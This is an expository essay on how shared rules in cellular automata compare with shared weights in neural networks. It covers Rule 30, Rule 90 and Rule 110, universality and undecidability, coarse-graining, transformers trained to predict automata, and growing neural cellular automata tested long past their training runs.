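# Reading shared weights and predicting behaviour in neural networks

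## Shared rules in cellular automata and neural networks

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together in discrete steps. Each cell is in one of a few states, and its next state depends only on its own current state and those of nearby cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* (2012) describes this last condition as the absence of action at a distance. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs whose constants, the weights, come from training on examples.

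Cellular automata and neural networks both use a shared rule, one fixed function that applies at many places or times. The rule acts on a state, which is the row or grid of cells in an automaton, and the text so far together with the numbers computed from it in a language model. Someone who has the rule table or the file of weights has the complete rule, but doesn't necessarily know what the whole system will do.

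### Two steps by hand

The simplest automata worth studying have a single row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a rule over three cells: the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a table with eight entries, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such tables. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight outputs as a binary number. Rule 30 has the outputs 00011110:

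| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state of centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Take a row with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else:

```
step 0:   0 0 0 1 0 0 0
step 1:   0 0 1 1 1 0 0
step 2:   0 1 1 0 0 1 0
```

In the first step, only three cells have a 1 in their neighbourhood. Their patterns are 001, 010 and 100, and the table gives 1 for all of them. In the second step, the five middle cells have the patterns 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, which give 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The same eight entries are enough to compute a row of any width for any number of steps. But the table doesn't directly give the row at step 1,000, and Rule 30's rows appear to stay random however long it runs. Rule 110, whose table differs from Rule 30's in three entries, can carry out any computation that a computer can.

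### The same kind of rule as a neural network

A convolutional network, a type common in image processing, applies one small block of weights at every pixel. *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (Gilpin, 2018) showed that such a network can represent any cellular automaton exactly. One layer collects the states in each cell's neighbourhood, and the layers after it work on each cell separately to compute the next state that the rule table would give.

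Gilpin's worked case is the Game of Life, John Conway's automaton on a square grid. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, a live cell survives with two or three live neighbours, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Write c for the cell's state (0 or 1) and n for its number of live neighbours. The first layer passes on c and computes four numbers, a₁ to a₄, where aₖ is n − k, or zero if that is negative. Two units and a sum finish the job:

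```
u = max(0,  4/3·a₂ − 8/3·a₃ − 1/3·a₄ − 1/3)
v = max(0,  3/2·c + 5/4·a₁ − 5·a₂ − 1/4·a₃ − 1/4·a₄ − 7/4)
next state = u + v
```

With three live neighbours, a₁ = 2, a₂ = 1 and the others are 0, so u = 1 and v = 0 whatever c is. With two live neighbours, a₁ = 1 and the others are 0, so u = 0, and v is 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one. Every other count gives 0 for both u and v. So u detects "three live neighbours" and v detects "alive with two live neighbours". A person can work this out from the weights, without running the network.

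Reading a network's rule from its weights is rarely easy. Gilpin points out that many different sets of weights compute the same automaton. One network may match each of the 512 possible neighbourhoods against its own template, while another narrows them down layer by layer. He also trained 2,560 networks on randomly chosen rules, and all of them learned their rule perfectly once outputs were rounded. He warns against taking this as evidence of generalisation, since the training images contained every possible neighbourhood, and a missing entry in an arbitrary table can't be inferred from the others. Training data for language can't cover every case in this way, because nobody can list all the possible inputs.

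### How a transformer produces text

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token's vector (a list of numbers) in a table and, in the simplest version, adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors.

The distinctive part of a layer is attention. At each position the layer multiplies the vector by three weight matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. The query at position n, multiplied with the key at an earlier position (or at n itself), gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the output at n is the average of the values with those numbers as weights. In the notation of *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), slightly simplified:

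```
α(n, n′)  = exp(score(n, n′)) / sum of exp(score(n, m)) over all m ≤ n
output(n) = sum of α(n, n′) · value(n′) over all n′ ≤ n
```

If three positions have scores 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their values were the single numbers 1, 0 and −1, the output would be their weighted average, about 0.58. Real values are long vectors, and a layer computes several such averages in parallel, one per attention head.

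After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to the position's vector, which then goes to the next layer. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The context is the text that the network conditions on, and the context window is its maximum length.

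### Four kinds of sharing

A cellular automaton applies the same rule table at every cell, just as a transformer layer applies the same weight matrices at every position. Sharing weights across positions lets a single network process ten tokens or ten thousand.

Rule 30 uses the same table at every time step, but an ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) writes this standard network as F_L(…F₂(F₁(X))), where each F has its own weights. Looped transformers, however, send the vectors through the same block of layers repeatedly. According to *Tying the Loop* (2026), the looped Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, match standard transformers of 4 and 8 billion. The strict looped transformers defined in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) are about as close to a rule table as language models get, because neither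 the number of weights nor their precision depends on the length of the input, the number of loops or the length of the generated text.

An ordinary transformer also reuses all its weights from one generated token to the next. The entire stack of layers runs once for each new token, and each output becomes part of the next input. Generating a token is therefore a better counterpart to a step of an automaton than passing through a layer is.

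Finally, weights are shared across instances, which are running copies of a model that each have their own context. Similarly, two grids can both run Rule 30 from different starting rows. When instances exchange messages, the output of one enters the context of another, and the copies form a larger system with one shared rule.

A shared rule can perform different operations depending on its input. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, tested this on small looped transformers that had to start at a node of a graph and follow eight arrows, with training that rewarded only the final answer. Within a single model, some walks advanced mainly one node per loop and others mainly two. The researchers then froze the layers and trained a linear map that changed only the vectors entering one extra loop. The extra loop advanced one node in 48.2% of cases without the map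 and 99.6% with it. A different map made it advance two nodes in 98.2% of cases. The weights were the same throughout, so the incoming state determined which operation they performed, much as three neighbouring cells determine which entry applies in Rule 30's table. The control became less reliable with repetition, and when the two maps were used in mixed order, accuracy after eight extra loops was 10.1%.

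### Where the likeness fails

*ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) describes both the resemblance between cellular automata and neural networks and its limits, starting with locality. Under a three-cell rule, influence travels at most one cell per step, so a cell at step 100 depends on at most 201 cells of the starting row. Attention does not have this limit, so the vector at the last position can depend on any earlier token in the context as early as the first layer.

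How much this matters for language is partly an empirical question. In *TextNCA*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) built a language model as a neural cellular automaton, in which the cell rule is a small trained network. The model's attention covers a window of 8 tokens, then 32, then 128, and the model applies the weights for each window size four times in a row. Each application of a window of w tokens extends the reach by w − 1 tokens, so the reach grows to 1 + 4·7 = 29 tokens, then 153, then 661. The model scored a perplexity of 60.3 (a measure of error in predicting text, where lower is better), against 52.8 for an ordinary six-layer transformer with slightly more weights. A control with the same sequence of windows but no repetition scored 64.5, so most of the performance came from the windows and little from the repeated rule. These models are tiny by current standards, and Mittal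 and colleagues built theirs to study the question rather than to compete with standard models.

The states also change differently. An automaton overwrites its row. A language model adds to its text and leaves the earlier tokens alone. A ring of n cells has only 2ⁿ possible rows, so under a fixed rule it must sooner or later repeat one and then cycle for ever, whereas a text that keeps growing never returns to an earlier state. (This holds until the context window fills up and something has to go.)

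The program also draws each token at random, so one context can lead to many continuations, and a prediction has to concern their probabilities. An operator can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, but has no comparable way to remove the influence of the outside world. Many language models now call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and the result enters the context as new text. The weights may determine how the model will respond to a search result, but they don't contain the result.

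A transformer can still behave like an automaton. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a construction where attention fetches each cell's two neighbours and a feed-forward layer of 14 units computes any chosen three-cell rule. A stack of T such blocks carries out T steps of the automaton.

### What counts as reading

Reading a rule table requires only having it. Reading weights means working out from the numbers what the network computes, as with u and v above. Reading activations means examining the intermediate numbers the network produces when it runs on a particular input.

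People often treat explaining a network by its weights and explaining it by its activations as the same thing. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace how this happened in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings. The aim of the 2020 blog post that launched the term was to explain neurons "in terms of their weights". By 2024, a workshop definition included both weights and activations, and many researchers now use the label for any inspection of a model's internals. The difference matters for prediction because activations are evidence about the inputs that were run, while the weights are the same for every input, including untested ones. A person's account of the weights can still be incomplete or wrong.

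An explanation of a network's activations is more convincing if intervening on them changes the output as expected. In the graph-walk models, Wu and colleagues copied the attention weights α from a run with the linear map into a run without it, leaving the values unchanged. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 61.6%. The reverse swap lowered it from 99.7% to 68.1%. Attention therefore accounts for a substantial part of the linear map's effect on accuracy, but not all of it.

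Even a perfect reading of a network's weights may leave out what one wants to know. The small transformer in *Spatial Induction Heads* predicts cells of cellular automata. Its first layer gathers the relevant neighbours, and its second finds earlier occurrences of the same pattern in the context. The weights encode this lookup procedure, so one would have to look in the context to find the automaton's rule.

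### Four kinds of prediction

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. "Predict its behaviour" covers at least four different achievements:

- (a) The next output for a given input. For Rule 30 this is the next row, and for a language model the probabilities of the next token.
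- (b) An average over a stated set of inputs. If every cell of a row is an independent fair coin flip, all eight patterns are equally likely, and since four of them give 1, half of the next row will be 1s on average. A language model's error rate on a defined collection of questions is a prediction of the same kind.
- (c) A property that holds for inputs of every length. Under Rule 30 the leftmost 1 of a row always gains a 1 directly to its left, however wide the row, because 001 gives 1 and 000 gives 0.
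- (d) Long-run behaviour once outputs feed back. The left edge of the Rule 30 pattern will have moved exactly a million cells after a million steps. For the cell under the starting point at that step, nobody knows a comparable shortcut.

Running the system settles (a) and, with enough samples, gives a good estimate of (b). No finite number of runs can establish (c), and for (d) the observer has to wait as long as the system takes. Reading the rule has the most potential to help with (c) and (d), which are also the least researched. Sharkey and colleagues observe that work on mechanisms has concentrated on predictions at a single time step, while many capabilities unfold over several. They add that tool-using systems pose a further difficulty, because it may not be possible to describe their surroundings formally.

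### Universal and undecidable

Two results from the theory of computation limit what can be achieved under (d). A system is computationally universal if, given the right starting state, it can carry out any computation a computer can. The Game of Life is an example. According to LifeWiki's *Universal computer*, Paul Rendell completed a fully universal machine made of Life cells in 2011, and in December 2024 another builder finished a 32-bit processor with 15 registers. Both machines use the unchanged rule of Life, with the program in the starting pattern.

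In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed a computationally universal cellular automaton that cannot sustain non-trivial self-replication, although a long tradition had suggested that universality implies self-replication.

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The standard example is whether a given program will ever stop. If a checker always answered correctly, a program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the answer, making the answer wrong. Some questions about universal automata are also undecidable. A computer built in Life can switch on a certain cell only when its program stops, so no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern and every cell, whether that cell will ever become live. Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in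 Cellular Automata*, sorted one-dimensional automata into four classes by their behaviour and drew the same conclusion about the fourth, which he thought was probably universal.

Undecidability applies to the whole family of cases, and particular cases can still be trivial. An empty Life grid, for example, stays empty. The result also requires an unlimited grid. On a finite grid, one can in principle run the automaton until a state repeats and find the answer that way, but even 300 cells have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states.

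## Rule 90 and Rule 110: two fully known rules

Rule 90 and Rule 110 are three-cell rules like Rule 30. Their tables differ in only three of the eight entries:

| Left, centre, right | Next state under Rule 90 | Next state under Rule 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 |

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. This operation is exclusive or (XOR), written ⊕. The cell's own state makes no difference. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, describes Rule 110 as two changes: a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. All other cells stay the same.

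Both rules are fully known, but working out a cell's state after a thousand steps takes little computation under Rule 90 and, as far as anyone knows, a great deal under Rule 110.

### A shortcut for Rule 90

Write x(i, t) for the state of cell i at step t. Applying Rule 90 twice gives:

```
x(i, t+2) = x(i−1, t+1) ⊕ x(i+1, t+1)
          = x(i−2, t) ⊕ x(i, t) ⊕ x(i, t) ⊕ x(i+2, t)
          = x(i−2, t) ⊕ x(i+2, t)
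```

The cell x(i, t) appears twice in the second line, and anything XORed with itself is 0. Two steps of Rule 90 therefore amount to one step with neighbours two places away. The same cancellation works at any distance. If s steps give the XOR of the two cells s places away, then 2s steps give x(i−2s) ⊕ x(i) ⊕ x(i) ⊕ x(i+2s), and the middle cell drops out again. Starting from s = 1, this covers 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. After 2ᵏ steps, a cell is the XOR of the two cells that were 2ᵏ places to its left and right at the start. A row with a single 1 makes this visible, because only two 1s are left at steps 1, 2 and 4:

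```
step 0:   0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
step 1:   0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0
step 2:   0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0
step 3:   0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0
step 4:   1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
```

Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the state of cell i after 1,024 steps is x(i−1024, 0) ⊕ x(i+1024, 0), a single XOR. Someone without this shortcut would have to simulate the cell's light cone, the set of earlier cells that could affect it under a three-cell rule. They would update 2,047 cells at the first step, 2,045 at the second, and so on down to one. The first 1,024 odd numbers add up to 1,024², so the simulation takes 1,048,576 updates.

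Other numbers of steps need a little more work. For example, 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, and each of these six jumps doubles the number of cells involved, so the answer is the XOR of 2⁶ = 64 cells. The worst case below 1,024 steps is 1,023, which takes ten jumps and 1,024 cells, still only about a thousandth of the work of simulating.

Rule 90 has this shortcut because it is additive. If someone XORs two starting rows cell by cell and runs the result, the outcome is the XOR of what the two rows would have produced separately. Rule 110 is not additive. Its table gives 1 for both 010 and 001, so an additive rule would have to give 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 for their combination, 011, but the table has 1 there. With l, c and r for the left, centre and right cells, Rule 110 is

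```
next state = c ⊕ r ⊕ c·r ⊕ l·c·r
```

and the products are the obstacle. Substituting this formula into itself yields longer products, which don't cancel in pairs as the terms of Rule 90 do.

That shows only that one trick fails. A cleverer one might still exist, though the main evidence against it is the range of computations Rule 110 can carry out.

### A computer made of moving patterns

In 1985 Wolfram conjectured that Rule 110 is computationally universal. Matthew Cook proved this while working as Wolfram's research assistant and published the proof in 2004 in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. The proof relies on patterns that appear in Rule 110's rows but can't be seen in its table. The rows can contain a regular background, which Cook calls ether, and small disturbances that travel across it at constant speeds, which he calls gliders. When gliders meet, they may pass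 through each other, disappear or produce new gliders, depending on their types and exact spacing.

The aim is to imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table. Cook does this through intermediate devices, the last of which, the cyclic tag system, is an invention of his proof. A cyclic tag system has a word made of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of shorter words. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the word. If that symbol was a 1, it also adds the current entry of the list to the end. Either way it moves on to the next entry, and it returns to the top after the last. Neary (2008), in *Small universal Turing machines*, gives an example with the list 001, 01, 11 and the starting word 011:

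| Word | Current entry | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 011 | 001 | delete 0 |
| 11 | 01 | delete 1, add 01 |
| 101 | 11 | delete 1, add 11 |
| 0111 | 001 | delete 0 |
| 111 | 01 | delete 1, add 01 |

According to Cotler and colleagues' summary, the proof that Rule 110 is universal needs two results. The first is that some cyclic tag system can simulate a universal Turing machine. The second is that Rule 110 can simulate a large class of cyclic tag systems, including one that can simulate a universal Turing machine.

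For the second result, Cook builds a starting row in three parts. The middle part holds the word, with a group of gliders for each symbol. The right part holds the list, which repeats forever and travels towards the word. The left part is an endless series of evenly spaced gliders, called ossifiers, which travel the other way. When the front of a list entry reaches the first symbol of the word, the collision destroys that symbol. If the symbol was a 1, the entry continues through the word as moving data until it meets the ossifiers, which turn it into stationary symbols at the far end. If it was a 0, the collision sets off gliders that wipe out the entry. The remaining symbols form the next word of the cyclic tag system.

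The timing has to be exact. In Cook's 2009 version, which shows how to translate any Turing machine into a starting row, the length of every list entry must be a multiple of six, or some collisions will happen at the wrong alignment. Ossifiers must also be far enough apart that none arrives before there is moving data to convert. Cook's original argument was long and worked through many cases. Richard (2008) later published a second proof that avoids most of that casework by using a formal notation for particles and collisions.

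Rule 110 keeps updating the row forever, so Cook needed a signal that the Turing machine had halted. In the 2009 construction, the sequence 01101001101000 appears somewhere in the row if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether this sequence will ever appear would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Likewise, no algorithm can always tell whether any single cell will ever pass through the states 1101010101111111 in sixteen successive steps.

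These results depend on the repeating patterns on both sides. If all cells outside a finite stretch are 0, some long-run questions about Rule 110 become easy. For example, Neary cites Klaus Sutner's observation that one can then always decide whether a given row will ever turn into another. The leftmost 1 moves exactly one cell to the left at every step, as it does under Rule 30, so its position in the target row determines the only step at which the two rows could match. One can then run the rule to that step and compare the rows. This works only for a complete target row, not for a fragment such as Cook's fourteen cells.

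### The cost of predicting a finite number of steps

Anyone can find the state of Rule 110 at step 1,000 by running the rule, so undecidability doesn't matter at a finite step. The amount of work a prediction takes still does. In *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, Neary and Woods (2006) proved that predicting the rule's state after a given number of steps is P-complete.

They studied the problem of deciding, given a starting row, a cell and a number t, whether the cell is 1 at step t. The number t is written in unary, as a string of t marks, so the input is at least as long as the number of steps. Direct simulation takes on the order of t² operations, as in the light cone above, so the problem is in P, the class of problems an algorithm can solve in time bounded by some fixed power of the input's length.

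Neary and Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, which means that it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it by a procedure that needs very little memory. The class NC contains the problems that a reasonable number of processors working together can solve very quickly, in a time that grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input's length. If predicting Rule 110 were in NC, every other problem in P would be too, and P and NC would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

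Predicting Rule 90 is in NC. A cell at step t is the XOR of at most t + 1 starting cells. Processors can XOR those cells in pairs, then XOR the results in pairs, and so on. With 1,024 cells this takes ten rounds.

Cook's construction was too slow to establish P-completeness because it used an ordinary tag system as an intermediate step. An ordinary tag system cannot track which symbols on its tape are adjacent, so it has to store the Turing machine's tape as a unary number, which is exponentially longer. Neary and Woods removed this step and had a cyclic tag system simulate t steps of a Turing machine in on the order of t³ log t steps. Neary's thesis later reduced this to t² log t. Rule 110 simulates the cyclic tag system in linear time, according to *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007).

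The conclusion drawn from P-completeness is conditional, because nobody has proved that P and NC differ. It also rules out only exponential savings. A method that predicts Rule 110 ten or a hundred times faster than simulation is compatible with what Neary and Woods proved, and block tables can provide savings of this kind. Finally, the result concerns the hardest starting rows, and a row of 0s is still easy to predict.

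### Predicting large-scale features

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome substantially faster than running it. He argued that many natural processes are irreducible and that this explains why physicists find complex systems hard to model. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld objected that physicists rarely want every detail and can, for instance, predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. This raises the question of whether a coarser description of an irreducible automaton might follow a simpler rule.

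Their method replaces blocks of cells with single symbols. Divide the row into blocks of N cells. For every possible content of three adjacent blocks, run the rule for N steps and record what the middle block becomes. Nothing is lost so far, and the result is simply a larger table. Next, choose a projection P that assigns a symbol to each possible block, with at least two different blocks sharing a symbol. The attempt succeeds if the symbols follow a rule of their own:

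```
P(row after N steps of the old rule) = (P(row) after one step of the new rule)
```

The equation must hold exactly for every starting row. If two triples of blocks have the same symbols but lead to different symbols, the projection fails and one has to try another.

Rule 146, for example, produces rows that look random. Its table gives 1 only for 111, 100 and 001. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and gave a block the symbol 1 only if all three cells were 1. These symbols follow Rule 128, where a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. To see why, suppose three adjacent cells are all 1. Each must have come from 111, 100 or 001, and the neighbourhoods of adjacent cells share two cells, so the previous row must have had five adjacent 1s. Those five must have come from seven, and those seven from nine, so three steps earlier there were three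 full blocks. Any stretch of three or more 1s therefore shrinks by one cell at each end per step, and no new one can form, however disorderly the rest of the row is.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four of Wolfram's classes. They found none for Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 or their mirror images and colour reversals, sixteen rules in all, and suspected that limited computing power was the reason. A block of N cells can be projected to a single 0 or 1 in 2 to the power of 2ᴺ ways, and they could search all of these only up to N = 4. For larger blocks, they merged two block contents and then any others that consistency required.

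The number 240 overstates how much one can predict. Many of these rules were simple to begin with, and some of the coarse versions contain almost no information. One coarse version of Rule 110 is an example. The pattern 01010 can occur in a starting row, but Rule 110 never produces it. A projection that marks 01010 with 1 and all other blocks of five with 0 therefore turns Rule 110 into Rule 0, which sets every cell to 0. The resulting prediction is exact and holds forever, but it is only that 01010 won't appear after the starting row. The researchers called this coarse version trivial.

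Israeli and Goldenfeld's other coarse versions of Rule 110 keep more information but simplify little. With blocks of twelve cells, 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks are redundant, which leaves 2,965 symbols and a rule that is still universal. Their longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, also notes that when N is 21, a table restricted to blocks that can recur needs only about 3% of its entries. This reduces the work by a constant factor but does not make Rule 110 decidable.

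A better example in the 2006 paper is a universal automaton with fourteen states, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Its design leaves some table entries open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them so that the cell keeps its current state. Grouping the cells into blocks of two then gives a coarse version with four symbols that never change. These symbols track three kinds of persistent structure in the original, but the coarse version omits the computation around those structures.

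So it has been proved that some features of a system can be easy to predict exactly even if its full state is irreducible. It is less clear how often those are the features people want to predict. Rule 146 gives the most informative result among the elementary rules, but as of 2004 nobody had proved it irreducible. The only elementary rule Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to have such a proof was Rule 110, and their only simple coarse version of it was Rule 0.

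### Wolfram's argument about machine learning

*What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (Wolfram, 2024) extended irreducibility to neural networks. Wolfram worked with small models he calls rule arrays, which are like cellular automata except that every cell at every step can use a different rule, chosen from a short list. In one experiment the list contained Rule 4 and Rule 146, and the goal was a pattern that starts from a single 1 and dies out after exactly 50 steps. Wolfram trained the array by repeatedly switching the rule at one randomly chosen place and keeping the change unless it made the result worse. This procedure reached the goal, and a similar one with 50,000 changes produced an array that approximately computed a simple numerical function.

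Most of the trained arrays looked complicated, and Wolfram could find no mechanism in them. For the 50-step task, he could easily design a solution by putting the second rule in the right place, but training usually found something else. Similarly, when he built arrays that compute the tables of Rule 30 and Rule 110, the ones he derived from a formula were large but understandable, while the smallest possible ones looked random.

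From this he concludes that training searches among the many complicated things that simple programs do and keeps whatever happens to give the right results, rather than constructing mechanisms. Since he expects these processes to be irreducible, he also expects no general explanation of how a trained network works, only "pockets of computational reducibility" where some regularity holds. He adds that people who want guarantees about a system's behaviour in advance have to make the system reducible, which gives up some of its computational power.

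The weakest step is from "complicated" to "irreducible". Wolfram doesn't prove that his trained arrays are irreducible, and writes only that they use what "we can expect to be" irreducible processes. His evidence is mostly how the arrays look, and Rule 90 shows how misleading that can be. If the cells of a starting row are independent fair coin flips, then so are the cells of every later row, and no statistical test on a single row would find a pattern. Yet a single XOR gives the value of any cell 1,024 steps ahead. The definition of irreducibility is also loose. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine, or how to tell a "superficial" saving from a real one.

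Training selects a network for a task, so a trained network is also not a random sample of possible programs. Wolfram argues that selecting for the right output doesn't select for simplicity, as his 50-step rule arrays show. But in a rule array, the rule can be chosen separately at every place and step, so the array can solve its task through a long series of one-off coincidences. A language model has to use the same weights at every position and on texts that weren't in its training data. This probably favours mechanisms that work for many inputs, though people may not be able to understand them. Some trained networks do have a mechanism that people can describe, such as the small transformer that predicts automata by looking up earlier occurrences of the same pattern.

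Explaining a process is different from predicting its outcome without running every step. Cook can say what each group of gliders in his construction represents and why each collision has its effect. This explains a Rule 110 run in detail, but it provides no way to find out whether the fourteen cells will ever appear. Irreducibility, where it holds, limits predictions of distant outcomes. Wolfram's claim that explanations will be rare is separate and needs evidence from real networks.

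Irreducibility matters more when a model's output becomes its next input than in a single pass through an ordinary transformer, because a single pass has a fixed number of layers and anyone can run them. Researchers now also study universality of the Rule 110 kind in language models.

### Transformers trained to forecast automata

A network that predicts an automaton could in principle learn shortcuts that people have missed. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) tested how far ahead small transformers can predict. He used rows of 20 cells and rules that depend on five cells rather than three, which gives about 4.3 billion possible rules. Each of the 950,000 training examples had its own random rule and random starting row. The network, a four-layer transformer, received ten successive rows and had to predict what came next. None of the test rules appeared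 in training.

The network predicted 96% of the cells in the next row correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, so it had learned to infer an unfamiliar rule from examples and apply it. But when Burtsev trained it to skip the next row and predict the one after it, accuracy fell to 80%, and for three or four steps ahead it was below 75%.

He then changed the training to find out what was missing. A network that had to output all four coming rows at once did much better at two steps (95%) but still reached only about 75% at three and four. Another network had to output the rule along with its prediction, and got 91% at two steps and about 85% beyond that. A network that received the rule as part of its input was nearly perfect at one and two steps but also dropped to about 75% at three and four. So even with the complete rule table, the network couldn't carry out enough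 successive steps within its four layers.

Depth seems to be the main reason. In the setting with several rows at once, Burtsev found that a transformer needed two layers to predict one step accurately, four for two steps, seven for three and ten for four. All the networks did better when they could output each row and continue from it, which gave them another full pass through the layers for every step.

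The rules may have had shortcuts, but training these small models from 2024 didn't find any that worked for rules in general. This isn't surprising given how Burtsev chose the rules. Only 32 of the 4.3 billion five-cell rules are XORs of some of their cells, as Rule 90 is, so the training data would almost never have included an example where jumping ahead is easy.

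## Neural cellular automata run beyond their training time

The cell rule of a neural cellular automaton is a small network, trained so that the whole grid reaches some goal after many steps. The definition in *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata* (Lemke, Ihm and colleagues, 2026) requires training to evaluate the result of at least two consecutive steps. Gilpin's networks learned from the correct next state of every cell, whereas here the designer specifies only a later outcome. Any rule that produces this outcome meets the specification, regardless of what the grid does afterwards.

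### One update of a growing automaton

In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata: Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis* (2020), Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues trained rules that grow a small picture, such as a lizard, from a single cell. They intended this as a toy model of how an embryo takes shape.

Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three are its colour, and a fourth, called alpha, is high in cells that belong to the picture. The other twelve, the hidden channels, have no assigned meaning, and training determines their use.

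An update begins with two fixed filters that measure how each of the 16 numbers changes across the cell's 3×3 neighbourhood. The horizontal filter multiplies the nine values by these factors and adds up the results:

```
−1  0  1
−2  0  2
−1  0  1
```

If alpha is 1 in the three cells on the right and 0 in the other six, the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The vertical filter has the same factors with rows and columns swapped and gives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. The cell therefore has an edge of the picture to its right and none above or below.

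The cell's own 16 numbers, 16 horizontal changes and 16 vertical changes make 48 inputs for the network. A layer of 128 units computes weighted sums of them and replaces negative results with zero. A second layer turns the 128 results into 16 numbers, which are added to the cell's state. All cells share the same 48·128 + 128·16 = 8,192 weights, consistent with the paper's figure of about 8,000 parameters.

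```
new state = state + mask · network(state, horizontal changes, vertical changes)
```

The mask is randomly 0 or 1 for each cell at each step, so about half the cells skip each update and the rule must work without all cells changing at once. Finally, a cell's values all return to zero if no alpha value in its 3×3 neighbourhood is above 0.1.

### Longer runs and the pool

In the first experiment, every training run started from one seed cell and lasted a random number of steps. After each run, training compared the cells' colours and alpha values with the target picture and changed the weights to reduce the difference. *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (Zuo, Shi and Liu, 2026) repeated this procedure with runs of between 64 and 96 steps and adjusted the weights 8,000 times.

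The trained rules produced their pictures on time, but when Mordvintsev and colleagues let them keep running, some patterns died out, some kept growing, and a few were almost stable. This could happen because training scored the picture only at the end of the run. A rule that had formed the lizard by then scored well even if it would have changed the lizard afterwards.

The researchers wanted the picture to be an attractor, a state to which the automaton returns from many starting points. They trained the rule using a pool of 1,024 states, all single seeds at first, because longer training runs would have needed more memory to store every intermediate state. Each round of training draws a few states from the pool, replaces the worst one with a fresh seed, runs the rule, adjusts the weights and puts the final states back. With runs of 64 to 96 steps, a state that has gone through five rounds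 is 320 to 480 steps old. The rule is therefore also trained on the finished, unfinished and deformed pictures it has produced.

Patterns from pool training persisted, but their response to damage varied. Mordvintsev and colleagues let three models grow for 100 steps, then removed half of the picture or a square from its centre. The lizard regrew well even though its training had included no damage, while other models did worse. The researchers then trained models with random circles erased from some of the pool states before each round. These models were much more robust, and they also repaired rectangular cuts, which their training had not included.

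### A controlled comparison

The 2020 evidence consisted mostly of animations of a few models. Zuo and colleagues trained thirty models, ten with each of the three methods, on pictures of a flower and a heart. All thirty were well within the required error at step 96. The researchers then ran them to step 4,096, about 43 times the longest training run. In a separate test, they measured how much of the error caused by a circular cut disappeared within 80 steps.

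| Training | Median error at step 96, in hundred-thousandths (flower / heart) | On target at step 4,096 | Damage repaired (flower / heart) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 6.6 / 1.9 | 2 of 10 | −46% / −46% |
| Pool | 11 / 6.1 | 10 of 10 | −7% / 4% |
| Pool and damage | 43 / 57 | 10 of 10 | 85% / 99% |

A negative figure means that the picture got worse after the cut. The models that mostly failed later had the lowest errors at step 96, so a test at the end of the training window would have ranked them first. Pool training reliably produced persistence but hardly any repair, which shows that the two properties are separate.

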